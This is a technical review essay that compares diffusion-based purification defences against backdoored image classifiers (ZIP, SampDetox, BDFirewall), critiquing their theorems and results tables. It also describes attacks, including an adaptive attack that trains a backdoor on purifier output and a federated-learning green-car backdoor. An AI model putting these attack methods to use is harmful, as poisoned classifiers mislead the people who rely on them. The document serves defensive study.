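| Dataset | Attack | CA, no defence | CA, ZIP | ASR, ZIP | PA, ZIP | PA, blur only | PA, ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 82.31% | 78.97% | 5.53% | 79.10% | 53.47% | 63.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 80.26% | 72.62% | 7.75% | 57.98% | 49.91% | 40.22% |
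| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 85.30% | 80.10% | 4.33% | 80.33% | 41.37% | 18.37% |
| German traffic signs | BadNets | 96.53% | 96.18% | 6.19% | 96.03% | 95.11% | 78.82% |
| German traffic signs | Blended | 96.58% | 95.74% | 8.53% | 81.27% | 73.91% | 56.41% |
| German traffic signs | PhysicalBA | 96.83% | 95.44% | 6.57% | 94.91% | 90.53% | 5.70% |
| Imagenette | BadNets | 84.99% | 84.05% | 7.55% | 83.97% | 79.94% | 70.72% |
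| Imagenette | Blended | 86.14% | 81.42% | 8.35% | 78.36% | 25.57% | 36.10% |
| Imagenette | PhysicalBA | 90.67% | 87.26% | 10.91% | 86.54% | 74.87% | 13.07% |

ZIP had the highest PA in every row, but the repair step sometimes added little. On traffic signs with a BadNets patch, blurring alone came within one percentage point of ZIP's PA. Signs have large, simple shapes that survive a blur. CIFAR-10 photographs depend more on detail, and repairing them raised PA by about 26 points.

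Shi and colleagues call ZIP "zero-shot" because it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. Their experimental settings, however, depended on the attack, which a customer who receives an unknown image wouldn't know. They set $\lambda$ to 2 for Blended and to 10 for the two patch attacks, BadNets and PhysicalBA. On Imagenette, the main results for BadNets match those of a separate test with 2×2 blurring, while the results for Blended and PhysicalBA match those with 4×4 blurring.

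The choice of blur matters little for BadNets. With 4×4 blurring, ZIP's CA was 82.77% instead of 84.05%, and its ASR was slightly lower. Using the 2×2 blur for every attack would have been worse, because it left an ASR of 26.11% for Blended. The effect of using a single $\lambda$ for every attack is harder to judge, because Shi and colleagues don't report Blended with $\lambda = 10$ or BadNets with $\lambda = 2$. A low value probably reduces clean accuracy, as it lets the model depart further from the original. On CIFAR-10, CA fell by 7.6 points in the Blended test and by 3.3 in the BadNets test.

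An attacker who knows the defence can turn it into part of the trigger. Shi and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the training images, purified these images with ZIP, gave them the target label and trained a new classifier. The classifier thus learned to respond to whatever ZIP leaves behind. At test time they sent images with the original trigger:

| Defence at test time | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blended |
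|---|---|---|
| None | 24.00% | 21.83% |
| ZIP with blur and greyscale, as in the attack | 79.89% | 75.21% |
| ZIP with blur only | 18.47% | 28.83% |
| ZIP with greyscale only | 73.52% | 40.71% |

The customer would have been much safer without ZIP in its original form, since the purifier supplied the pattern the classifier had learned. Shi and colleagues conclude that switching to another transformation mitigates the attack. Their results support this for blur but barely for greyscale, which left the BadNets attack almost fully effective.

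ZIP uses DDIM with 20 steps to reduce its running time. It can also tile small images into a larger one and purify them together. Tiling 64 CIFAR-10 images into one 256×256 image made it 33 times faster. Screening images with SCALE-UP and purifying only the suspicious ones made it 39 times faster in a test where 5% of the images carried triggers, but the defence is then no longer query-free.

### SampDetox: how much noise each trigger withstands

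Noise can also disturb a trigger, as blurring does. DiffPure, a defence against other kinds of manipulated image, adds noise to the whole picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. In Shi and colleagues' Imagenette tests, ASRs after DiffPure were 91.41% for BadNets and 43.82% for Blended. Adding more noise would destroy more of the trigger, but also more of the picture.

SampDetox is the first of these whole-image methods to match separate stages to different kinds of trigger. Yang and colleagues based it on a study of ten attacks, each on 200 random CIFAR-10 images. For every triggered image $x_p$ and its clean original $x_c$ they computed a visibility score,

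$$v = \frac{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x_c,x_p)}{2},$$

where SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. They also mixed each triggered image with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_m = (1-\eta)\,x_p + \eta\,\epsilon ,$$

and took the noise share $\eta_r$ at which the image leaves the target class as the trigger's robustness. One image with a WaNet warp had $v = 0.005$ and $\eta_r = 0.072$. A BadNets example scored 0.045 and 0.075, and a SIG example 0.197 and 0.432.

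Yang and colleagues conclude that triggers with $v$ below 0.13 have a robustness below 0.18, so light noise destroys them, and that triggers with a robustness of at least 0.18 are highly visible, so a defender can locate them. These conclusions are logically equivalent because their slides use the same two thresholds for both. If no faint trigger is robust, then every robust trigger is visible. The examples they print include at least one small exception, an image with $v = 0.102$ and $\eta_r = 0.182$.

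### Light noise everywhere, then strong noise where the picture changed

The defender has no clean original, so they can't compute $v$ for an incoming image. SampDetox compares the image with its own repaired version instead:

1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole image and removes them with the diffusion model. This should break faint triggers.
2. It compares the result with the incoming image, window by window, to get a value for each pixel. A visible trigger should have changed more than its surroundings.
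3. It adds new noise to the repaired image, with up to 120 steps for each pixel depending on that value.
4. It removes this noise from step 120 downwards. Each pixel stays as it is until the countdown reaches its own noise level and then joins in.

In the last stage, the network receives an image whose noise level varies between pixels, although it was trained on images with the same noise level at every pixel. Yang and colleagues' theory does not cover this mismatch.

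Step 3 of the printed algorithm also appears to contain an error. It multiplies 120 by each pixel's SSIM value, which measures similarity, so an unchanged pixel with a similarity of 0.95 would get 114 steps of noise, and a pixel in a badly altered patch with a similarity of 0.2 would get 24. The text describes the reverse. The results suggest that the experiments used a measure of difference, such as 1 − SSIM, which would give these pixels 6 and 96 steps. When Yang and colleagues raised the global noise in the first stage from 20 to 40 steps, average CA dropped from 90.65% to 82.30%. Well over 100 steps on nearly every pixel would have lowered CA far more, but the second stage hardly changed it. An implementation of SampDetox based on the printed algorithm would need to reverse the SSIM map.

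The strength of 20 or 120 steps depends on the noise schedule. On pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the standard deviation of the noise is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$:

| Schedule, 1,000 steps in total | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, which Yang and colleagues say they used | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Linear, the other common choice | 0.08 | 0.38 |

One brightness level out of 255 is about 0.008 on this scale. The cosine values therefore equal about 5 and 25 brightness levels, and the linear values about 10 and 48.

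These strengths can be compared with those in the robustness study if the study scaled its pixels the same way. The noise share of 0.072 that broke the WaNet example is a noise-to-picture ratio of 0.072/0.928, or about 0.078. Twenty steps give a ratio of 0.076 on the linear schedule but only 0.042 on the cosine one. The SIG example needs a ratio of 0.76, and even 120 steps reach only 0.41 on the linear schedule and 0.20 on the cosine one. Noise alone should therefore not defeat SIG, so any success SampDetox has against it must come partly from the repair.

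### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two random sources apart. After $t$ steps of noise, the divergence between the noisy clean image and the noisy triggered image is

$$\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\lVert x_c - x_p\rVert^2}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)} .$$

The theorem is correct that this value shrinks as $t$ grows, and Yang and colleagues take it as the theoretical basis for using noise to reduce a trigger's effect. But the formula applies to any two images. If $x_c$ is a ship and $x_p$ is a horse, the divergence between them shrinks by exactly the same factor. If the squared distance between the ship and the horse is 30 times that between the ship and its triggered copy, the ratio stays at 30 at every noise level. The theorem therefore can't show that the trigger disappears while the meaning of the picture survives.

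The theorem also doesn't show how much noise is enough. Suppose a 3×3 colour patch changes each of its 27 pixel values by 1 on the scale from −1 to 1. On the cosine schedule, the divergence is about 7,700 after 20 steps and about 330 after 120. Even at 330, someone who knew the patch could almost always tell the two noisy images apart. If this much noise defeats the backdoor, it does so because of how the classifier and the diffusion model respond to noisy patches, which the theorem does not describe.

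The second theorem supports the search for visible triggers. It states that after noising and repair, the region with the trigger changes more per pixel than the clean region. From the equations above, the change at a pixel is

$$\hat x_0 - x_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\bigl(z - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\bigr),$$

a fixed multiple of the network's error in estimating the noise there. The proof assumes that the diffusion model has learned nothing about triggers, and that it therefore makes larger errors on trigger pixels than on clean ones. Since the change is just a multiple of the error, this assumption is practically the conclusion.

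The assumption is plausible for a garish checkerboard on a smooth sky but doubtful for a plain yellow square on a lawn, because a denoiser can restore a flat colour more easily than blades of grass. The theorem also needs a clean region for comparison, and a full-image overlay such as SIG leaves no clean region.

### What each stage contributes

Yang and colleagues measured the first stage alone and then both stages together, on CIFAR-10:

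| Attack | Average $v$ | ASR, stage one | PA, stage one | ASR, both | PA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.052 | 6.61% | 88.15% | 2.11% | 90.15% |
| Dynamic | 0.098 | 3.82% | 85.62% | 1.45% | 88.62% |
| Label Consistent | 0.121 | 34.75% | 61.45% | 1.55% | 74.36% |
| TrojanNN | 0.137 | 46.86% | 35.51% | 1.86% | 89.95% |
| SIG | 0.185 | 92.33% | 9.48% | 11.03% | 65.06% |
| Blended | 0.067 | 1.86% | 86.65% | 1.96% | 86.65% |
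| Low Frequency | 0.005 | 3.02% | 87.50% | 3.02% | 87.40% |
| WaNet | 0.005 | 5.60% | 88.91% | 5.59% | 88.92% |
| ISSBA | 0.006 | 1.61% | 86.50% | 1.60% | 86.51% |
| BPP | 0.009 | 6.15% | 84.84% | 6.15% | 84.83% |

The first stage was enough for the last five attacks, and adding the second made no difference. The second stage was essential for Label Consistent, TrojanNN (whose trigger is a picture of a white apple) and SIG. These results are good evidence for treating different triggers differently, and they don't depend on the theorems.

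The defence remained weakest against SIG. About one triggered image in nine still received the target label, and PA reached only 65.06%, compared with a clean accuracy of 83.71%. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 38.07% and 55.24%. ShrinkPad, a crude method, cut SIG's ASR to a lower 8.35% in the same CIFAR-10 tests, with a PA of 59.75%, but it also lowered CA to 64.19%.

The result for Blended depends on the repair as well as the noise. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues added noise without repairing the image. This cut CA from 93.85% to 71.14%, but 25.78% of triggered images still received the target label. After SampDetox's first stage, only 1.86% did, so the diffusion model apparently removes some of the faint overlay.

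Averaged over the ten attacks, SampDetox lowered CA from 90.9% to 88.6% and left an ASR of 3.6% and a PA of 84.2%. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose the step counts of 20 and 120 by testing on the same ten attacks. Their tests of different step counts are also hard to reconcile with the table above, which gives an average ASR of 3.65% for the five faint attacks, compared with 1.73% after 20 steps in those tests. The trend is still informative. Cutting the second stage from 120 steps to 40 raised average ASR on the visible attacks from 2.34% to 30.07%, while extending it to 250 lowered PA from 85.22% to 77.03%.

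### Does whole-image similarity mislead the defence?

Li and colleagues, who designed BDFirewall, argue that SampDetox may give a small, strong patch too little noise because the patch barely changes the similarity score for the whole image, and so counts as barely visible. Scoring the whole image does dilute the effect of a small patch. If a patch destroyed all similarity in a tenth of the picture and left the rest untouched, $v$ would be only 0.05, almost exactly the average for BadNets. Dynamic and Label Consistent also fall below the 0.13 line, although Yang and colleagues classify all three attacks as visible.

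The objection applies more to the study than to the running defence, because SampDetox never sorts incoming images by $v$ and its map gives each pixel a value based on that pixel's neighbourhood. BadNets is also a poor example, since light noise alone cut its ASR to 6.61% in Yang and colleagues' data. Label Consistent is a better one. Its average $v$ of 0.121 puts it among the triggers that light noise should destroy, yet more than a third of its triggered images still received the target label after the first stage.

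A more serious problem would arise if the first stage returned a strong patch almost unchanged. Noise of 5 or 10 brightness levels doesn't hide a black-and-white checkerboard, and a good denoiser might restore it faithfully. The map would then show little difference at the patch, and the second stage would not remove it. This did not happen often in Yang and colleagues' tests, where PA under BadNets was 90.15%, but Li and colleagues report that SampDetox often removes triggers incompletely and damages clean features.

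### Natural triggers, prepared attackers and unfamiliar pictures

A diffusion model may restore a trigger that looks like an ordinary part of a photograph. When Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox against the composite backdoor attack (CBA), which joins two natural images to form the trigger, the ASR fell only from 90.17% to 37.28%, with a PA of 38.45%. They expect the same difficulty with physical objects as triggers. SampDetox reduced the ASR to below 2% on CIFAR-10 for two other attacks with natural-looking triggers: Refool, which adds reflections, and DFST, which changes the picture's style. Their average robustness was only 0.076 and 0.137, respectively, so the noise destroyed the triggers and left the diffusion model nothing to restore.

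Yang and colleagues also trained backdoors on noisy triggered images to make the triggers more robust. At a noise share of 0.3 in training, WaNet failed even without a defence, with an ASR of 1.36%. BadNets kept an ASR of 82.12% at that level, which SampDetox cut to 2.33%. But Yang and colleagues did not try the attack that worked against ZIP, in which the attacker trains on images that have already passed through the purifier. SampDetox also leaves traces in every image, so an attacker could try to use them in the same way.

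Both ZIP and SampDetox need a diffusion model that suits the customer's images. Using a model trained on ImageNet to clean CIFAR-10 images lowered SampDetox's PA by about 5 points for BadNets and 9 for SIG. Fine-tuning the model on clean CIFAR-10 images, equal in number to 5% of the test set, recovered nearly all of the loss. The drop was much larger on photographs of celebrities' faces. A classifier for 100 people had a clean accuracy (CA) of 94.38%, which fell to 55.47% when SampDetox used the ImageNet model. CA was 90.27% with a diffusion model trained on a different subset of the same face collection, and 88.56% with the ImageNet model fine-tuned on faces.

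SampDetox also works less well on fine textures. In the BadNets test, it lowered clean accuracy from 65.42% to 57.46% on a dataset of textures such as fabrics and surfaces, a loss of 8 points compared with 2.4 on CIFAR-10. It still did better on the texture dataset than the six other methods Yang and colleagues tried.

The full procedure takes up to 140 denoising steps. Yang and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per image, compared with 0.04 for classification alone. Using DDIM to take only every twentieth step cut the time to 0.07 seconds and barely changed the results. Li and colleagues reported that the full version was more than 1,000 times slower than classification alone, rather than about 11 times. These ratios depend heavily on the plain classifier's speed, and 0.04 seconds is slow for a small image on a modern graphics card.

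## Removing triggers in three stages, from the most to the least visible

SampDetox uses one method, noise followed by repair, and varies only its strength. BDFirewall, which Li and colleagues released in August 2025, uses a separate method for each type of trigger. It first cuts out patches and repaints the holes, then estimates any faint overlay and subtracts it, and finally adds light noise and rebuilds the picture. Because BDFirewall never queries the classifier, it can't determine which steps an image needs, so it applies all three to every image.

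Li and colleagues class patch triggers as high-visibility. They tested BadNets, Input-aware, TrojanNN with its apple logo, and Label Consistent, which uses four small grids. The semi-visibility class contains the overlays Blended, SIG and Low Frequency, which uses a smooth pattern without the sharp detail that some detectors use to recognise a trigger. The low-visibility class contains the near-invisible triggers WaNet, BPP, ISSBA and WaveAttack, which hides its pattern with a wavelet transform.

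### Stage one: marking the clean area and repainting the rest

The defender doesn't know what the attacker's patch looks like, so Li and colleagues make their own patches. They paste triangles, squares and circles filled with mosaics, random noise or a solid colour onto clean proxy images, varying the position, shape and pattern during training. A segmentation network learns to mark untouched pixels as 1 and pasted ones as 0. Li and colleagues frame the task as finding the clean area because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually related, while patches can look like anything.

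The training loss has two parts. Cross-entropy scores each pixel separately, which is a problem when the patch is small. A 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, so a network that marks everything as clean is already right about 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues therefore add a Dice loss, which measures overlap between the correct mask $m$ and the predicted mask $\hat m$:

$$L_{\text{Dice}} = 1 - \frac{2\sum_p m_p \hat m_p}{\sum_p m_p + \sum_p \hat m_p} .$$

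Dice losses usually help with small regions, but this one measures overlap with the large clean area. A network that missed the patch completely would have a loss of $1 - 2\cdot 1015/(1015+1024)$, or about 0.004, where 0 is perfect. If the formula measured overlap with the patch instead, the same mistake would give a loss of 1. The network finds patches well in the tests, so either the experiments used the second version or the network learned mainly from the cross-entropy loss.

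The first masks were often ragged at the edges of the patch. To sharpen them, Li and colleagues used a module from research on removing visible watermarks. The module combines the network's late features with earlier, more detailed ones.

A second network repaints the marked area. It receives the image and the mask together, and its training loss counts errors only inside the hole. If $\hat x$ is its output, the result of stage one is

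$$x_1 = x\odot m + \hat x\odot(1-m),$$

so pixels marked as clean pass through unchanged.

BDMAE and TRIM find a patch by its effect on the classifier's prediction, whereas BDFirewall's first stage uses only the patch's appearance. This stage can therefore find two patches at once even if one masks the other's effect, but it may also erase a real detail that looks pasted on, such as a sticker on a car.

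The network identified triggers by appearance, so when Label Consistent's black-and-white grid lay on a black background, the network marked only the white squares. The unmarked black squares did no harm because they were indistinguishable from the background.

### Stage two: treating the picture as noise

An overlay can't be removed by cutting out one region and repainting it. Li and colleagues instead train a denoising network to remove the picture and keep the overlay, the reverse of normal denoising. They call this "de-cleaning". They reason that overlays vary without limit, whereas clean photographs from one task have a lot in common, so a network can learn from proxy images what to remove.

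For each clean image $x$ they generate an overlay $\Delta$ of coloured shapes on a random background and mix it in, as the Blended attack does, at a random weight $w$ between 10% and 40%. The network $g$ then trains on the clean images and the mixtures $x_w$ with a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{overlay}} = \lVert \Delta - g(x_w)\rVert_2, \qquad L_{\text{clean}} = \lVert g(x)\rVert_2,$$

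$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \frac{\exp(h_w\cdot h_\Delta/\tau)}{\exp(h_w\cdot h_\Delta/\tau)+\exp(h_w\cdot h_x/\tau)} .$$

The first loss rewards the network for reproducing the overlay. The second rewards an entirely black output when the image has no overlay, so that nothing gets subtracted. In the third, $h_w$, $h_\Delta$ and $h_x$ are the network's internal features for the mixture, the overlay and the clean image, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences between them. Li and colleagues added it because the first two losses left the network confusing mixtures with clean images. The defence then computes

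$$x_2 = x_1 - g(x_1).$$

Minimising the third loss as printed moves the mixture's features towards those of the clean image, the reverse of what Li and colleagues intend. Taking the negative logarithm of this fraction, as the standard contrastive loss does, would correct the direction.

The first loss also doesn't fit the subtraction. A pixel of brightness 200 under an overlay pixel of 50 at $w = 0.2$ comes out at 170. If the network returned the overlay itself, 50, the subtraction would give 120. If it returned only the overlay's share of the mixture, 10, the result would be 160, which is the original at 80% brightness. The subtraction would recover 200 only if the network returned the whole change, −30. Li and colleagues show outputs so faint that they also print a version magnified three times, so the trained network probably predicted the overlay's share or the change rather than the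 overlay at full strength.

### Stage three: light noise and 20 steps of repair

The last stage repeats the first stage of SampDetox, adding 20 steps of noise to the whole image and then denoising it for 20 steps. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the diffusion model that Yang and colleagues published.

In their introduction, they describe this stage as a "single-step" diffusion model. The method and the main experiments use 20 steps, and their own tests of faster versions suggest that a single step would have ruined the defence. These versions use DDIM to skip steps:

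| Denoising steps | Time for 64 images | PA, BadNets | PA, Blended | PA, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 s | 84.73% | 74.69% | 84.44% |
| 5 | 0.29 s | 81.78% | 61.83% | 76.15% |
| 1 | 0.08 s | 44.15% | 19.08% | 46.97% |

Leaving the noise in place was sometimes worse than adding none. With only the first two stages, the attack success rate (ASR) of SIG was 14.94%. Adding noise without repair raised it to 53.26%.

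### A patch and an overlay on their way through

Suppose the ship image carries a BadNets grid in its corner and the classifier labels it "horse". Stage one marks the grid and fills that area with water, which should be enough to restore the label "ship". Stage two has no trigger left to find, but its output is never perfectly black, so subtracting it from the image shifts the colours slightly. Stage three then adds noise to the trigger-free image and rebuilds it imperfectly.

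If the trigger is instead a faint Hello Kitty laid over the ship, stage one should mark every pixel as clean and leave the image as it is. Stage two estimates the overlay and subtracts it, leaving traces where the estimate was wrong. The noise in stage three has a good chance of disrupting those traces.

Li and colleagues switched stages on and off on CIFAR-10 to see what each one does. The cells give poisoned accuracy (PA) and then ASR, in per cent:

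| Stages in use | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.67 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 99.43 | 0.07 / 99.92 | 9.77 / 89.68 |
| Two | 5.08 / 94.91 | 70.21 / 26.14 | 71.84 / 14.94 | 35.87 / 59.73 |
| Three | 4.95 / 95.03 | 39.35 / 53.14 | 1.00 / 98.88 | 84.54 / 1.35 |
| One and two | 87.04 / 1.74 | 70.20 / 26.15 | 71.80 / 14.94 | 13.03 / 86.23 |
| Two and three | 6.24 / 92.98 | 74.43 / 4.03 | 74.53 / 2.71 | 84.80 / 2.56 |
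| All three | 84.73 / 2.38 | 74.69 / 4.01 | 74.71 / 1.95 | 84.44 / 2.77 |

The best evidence for the three-stage design is that different triggers require different stages. Stage one removes the patch trigger but does not affect the others. WaNet requires only stage three. Blended requires the last two stages together, since subtraction alone leaves an attack success rate of 26% and noise alone leaves 53%.

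Some of the figures are puzzling, though. Stage three on its own had no effect on BadNets in this test, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the same number of steps cut its ASR to 6.61%. The benefit of a separate patch stage therefore depends on which experiment is more typical. Stage one should leave a warped image alone, and running it before stage two makes no difference on Blended and SIG. On WaNet, however, it raises the ASR from 59.73% to 86.23%. Li and colleagues attribute stage two's effect on WaNet to accidental damage from its imperfect output, which doesn't explain why stage one would undo that effect.

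### The price of running every stage on every image

The defence should have stopped after stage one for the ship with the patch. On BadNets, that stage alone gave a PA of 90.67% and an ASR of 0.92%. With all three stages, PA fell to 84.73% and ASR rose to 2.38%, so the unneeded repairs caused about six more triggered images in a hundred to be misclassified. The later stages also lowered PA by about three points on TrojanNN and Input-aware, although they reduced ASR by one to two points.

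Clean images need none of the stages, and their accuracy (CA) fell by an average of 4.3 points over the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues report only PA and ASR for the separate stages, so it isn't clear which stage lowers CA the most. On BadNets, adding stage two to stage one lowered PA by 3.6 points, and adding stage three instead lowered it by 4.0.

A defender could save some work by stopping whenever stage one finds a patch. But an attacker who expected this could add a harmless sticker to an image with a Blended trigger, and the defence would stop after finding the sticker, leaving the overlay to reach the classifier untouched.

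### Why the noise comes last

Li and colleagues had two reasons for their order. The first stage looks for sharp breaks between a patch and its surroundings, and noise followed by repair smooths such breaks away. Noise also mixes an overlay more thoroughly with the picture, which makes it harder to separate. They tested all six orders, and the ASRs mostly bear them out:

| Order | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet |
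|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, overlay, noise (chosen) | 2.38% | 4.01% | 1.95% | 2.77% |
| Overlay, patch, noise | 0.65% | 4.00% | 0.33% | 1.48% |
| Patch, noise, overlay | 2.77% | 26.32% | 26.00% | 1.47% |
| Overlay, noise, patch | 33.28% | 3.29% | 4.84% | 1.45% |
| Noise, patch, overlay | 24.95% | 26.38% | 25.93% | 1.43% |
| Noise, overlay, patch | 28.34% | 26.21% | 25.35% | 1.10% |

The ASR of BadNets rises sharply whenever the noise stage runs before the patch stage. It is 24.95% when the noise stage runs first and the other two keep their order, and peaks at 33.28% when the noise stage runs second and the patch stage last. For Blended, running the noise stage before the subtraction stage leaves an ASR of about 26%, the same as with no noise stage. WaNet is easy to defeat with the stages in any order.

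The order of the first two stages hardly matters. Removing the overlay before the patch gave a slightly lower ASR on all four attacks in the table, but lowered PA by 1.5 points on BadNets and 1.6 on WaNet. The test therefore supports putting the noise last, but gives little evidence that a defence has to work from the most visible trigger to the least.

### Results on 11 attacks

The main CIFAR-10 results are for a residual network, with BDFirewall's own networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from a separate test in which Li and colleagues trained BDFirewall's networks on CIFAR-100.

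| Attack | CA, no defence | CA | PA | ASR | PA, CIFAR-100 as proxy | ASR, CIFAR-100 as proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.33% | 87.13% | 84.73% | 2.38% | 79.34% | 2.61% |
| Input-aware | 90.67% | 86.51% | 82.83% | 3.47% | 77.11% | 3.91% |
| TrojanNN | 93.44% | 88.77% | 84.72% | 2.25% | 77.57% | 2.61% |
| Label Consistent | 91.79% | 87.63% | 87.28% | 1.42% | 82.51% | 1.31% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 88.52% | 74.69% | 4.01% | 71.28% | 5.23% |
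| Low Frequency | 93.19% | 88.27% | 79.26% | 4.41% | 72.30% | 7.82% |
| SIG | 90.13% | 87.78% | 74.71% | 1.95% | 70.19% | 8.41% |
| ISSBA | 93.81% | 91.87% | 90.72% | 0.93% | 87.51% | 0.75% |
| BPP | 90.69% | 87.82% | 82.77% | 1.27% | 78.12% | 1.02% |
| WaNet | 91.24% | 85.59% | 84.44% | 2.77% | 80.50% | 1.23% |
| WaveAttack | 92.33% | 84.57% | 80.69% | 2.76% | 76.78% | 5.23% |

Average ASR was 2.5% and average PA was 82.4%. Overlays remain the hardest family, with an average PA of 76%, compared with about 85% for each of the other two. On Blended, roughly one in five triggered images was no longer classified as the target label but was still misclassified. Subtraction usually disables the overlay but doesn't fully restore the image underneath.

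Li and colleagues report that BDFirewall raised PA by an average of 29.64 points over the better of ZIP and SampDetox across three datasets. Nearly all of that gain comes from patches and overlays, where it averaged about 44 points. On near-invisible triggers it averaged 1.7 points, which makes sense because stage three is SampDetox's own method. The large gains are also partly due to weak results for SampDetox, which had a PA of 3.13% against SIG in these tests but 65.06% in Yang and colleagues' own.

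Results on the other datasets varied with the difficulty of the task. On Imagenette, which Li and colleagues resized to 160×160 pixels, average CA fell by only 1.4 points and PA averaged 78.4%. On the much harder CIFAR-100, average CA fell from 66.5% to 58.2%, and PA averaged 50.8% and was only 38.59% against SIG. With 100 similar classes, small errors in the repaired picture are more likely to change the label.

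The defence doesn't use the classifier, so it isn't tied to a particular one. Li and colleagues tested it against seven of the attacks on a vision transformer, MobileNetV2 (a small network for phones) and two residual networks. ASR never exceeded 6.89%, and CA fell by an average of 2.4 points for the transformer and 5.5 for the larger residual network. The defence was still weak against overlays. In the Blended test, the transformer correctly classified 94.80% of purified clean images but only 75.42% of purified triggered ones.

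### How much the proxy data matter

Training on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered average CA by a further 5.3 points and average PA by 4.9, and raised average ASR by 1.1. The main effect was on individual attacks, with ASR rising from 1.95% to 8.41% for SIG and from 4.41% to 7.82% for Low Frequency. This fits the design of stage two, which can only subtract a clean image if it has learned what clean images look like.

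The test was also mild, because the photographs in CIFAR-100 are the same size and general kind as those in CIFAR-10 and differ only in subject. A customer who trained the networks on everyday photographs and then sent in X-rays should expect a larger drop. Miah and Bi count dependence on the dataset among the main weaknesses of existing purifiers.

Yu and colleagues excluded methods that need clean task data from their comparison, so there is no direct test of BDFirewall against SemPurify. They say BDFirewall uses clean images to set its detection thresholds, but Li and colleagues use them to train the networks, which is a heavier requirement. SemPurify uses the same process for all triggers instead of separate stages. It blurs each image and rebuilds it with a text-to-image generator, guided by tags and visual features that a recognition model extracted before the blur. On CIFAR-10, it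 reached a PA of 82.84% against a Blended attack with a noise pattern at the same weight of 0.2. BDFirewall reached 74.69%, but with a different network and a Hello Kitty pattern, so these results don't show which method is better. They do suggest that estimating and subtracting an overlay isn't the only way to recover the picture, and may not be the best.

### Checking the speedup

Speed is one of the paper's main selling points. The abstract promises an inference time up to 111 times shorter than that of the baselines. The measured times were:

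| | ZIP | SampDetox | BDFirewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 7.49 s | 0.40 s | 0.12 s |
| 64 images | 39.68 s | 118.77 s | 0.65 s |
| 128 images | 80.50 s | 238.48 s | 0.81 s |

Li and colleagues report that BDFirewall is 111 times faster than the faster baseline on 128 images, but their times of 0.81 and 80.50 seconds give a speedup of about 99. Their reported speedup of 294 over SampDetox does match the table. SampDetox's batch times are odd, though. At 0.40 seconds per image, it would purify 128 images one after another in about 51 seconds, less than a quarter of the time it took to purify them together. BDFirewall is about 63 times faster than SampDetox would be if run on one image at a time.

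For a customer who sends one photograph, BDFirewall is about three times as fast as SampDetox run at full length. Yang and colleagues also tested a shortened version of SampDetox that took about a seventh of the time. The same reduction here would bring SampDetox down to about 0.06 seconds, half of BDFirewall's time.

Denoising takes up nearly all of BDFirewall's running time. The full defence takes 0.65 seconds for a batch of 64 images, while the version that adds noise but skips the repair takes 0.02 seconds, so the 20 denoising steps account for about 0.63 seconds. The full defence is roughly 30 times slower than classification alone.

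### A stronger wave

Li and colleagues also changed the triggers to check that the networks didn't work only on the standard ones. A larger grid, a random 3×3 patch, a Firefox logo in place of the apple and a second Hello Kitty made little difference. However, a SIG variant with a wave that brightens or darkens pixels by up to 40 levels out of 255 reduced PA to 59.12%, with an ASR of 7.67%. SampDetox did far worse on the same attack, with a PA of 4.01%.

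They explain that removing a wave of this strength severely damages the picture because the wave spans about 80 levels from peak to trough. That can't be the whole explanation, because if stage two knew the wave exactly, subtracting it would restore every pixel that the wave hadn't pushed to pure black or pure white. The damage must come largely from errors in estimating the wave, which do more damage when the wave is stronger.

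The wave's spacing may also matter. Judging by their labels, the strong SIG variant has three waves across the image, and the weaker one, which BDFirewall handled well, has six at half the strength. A broad wave looks more like ordinary shading, so a network might well treat it as part of the scene. Because the variants differ in both spacing and strength, the test can't separate the effects of the two.

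### Triggers that belong to the object

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the green-car backdoor that defeated BDFirewall. In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own devices, and a server averages the results. CIFAR-10 contains 30 pictures of green cars. The paper gave 27 of them to a malicious participant, who trained a copy to label them "bird" and scaled up its changes so that averaging would not cancel them out. After one round, the shared model labelled almost 100% of the held-out test images as birds, and its accuracy on the main task didn't suffer. The test images were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the exact rate means little, but the backdoor clearly worked. The attack also worked when the trigger was racing stripes on the car or a striped wall behind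 it.

When the trigger is a natural feature, such as a car's green colour, nobody has to alter the picture to activate the backdoor, so the first two stages have nothing to cut out or subtract. If the noise in stage three disturbed the colour, the diffusion model would probably restore it, since it has learned to generate green cars. A purifier would have to repaint the car in another colour to defeat the backdoor, and the defender has no reason to suspect green in particular.

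BDFirewall worked well against PhysicalBA and Refool, two other attacks with natural-looking triggers that Li and colleagues had expected to defeat it too. In both, the attacker adds something to an existing picture, so the defence has something to remove.

They conclude that the green-car failure matters little in practice, because the attacker needs a particular subclass of images to poison and can't add the trigger to arbitrary pictures. This is partly right, since a green-car trigger wouldn't help an attacker who wants a car to ignore any stop sign. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe the opposite attack, in which a model for reading road signs mistakes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. The attacker would need no access to the cameras or the billboards, and every car running the model would make the mistake.

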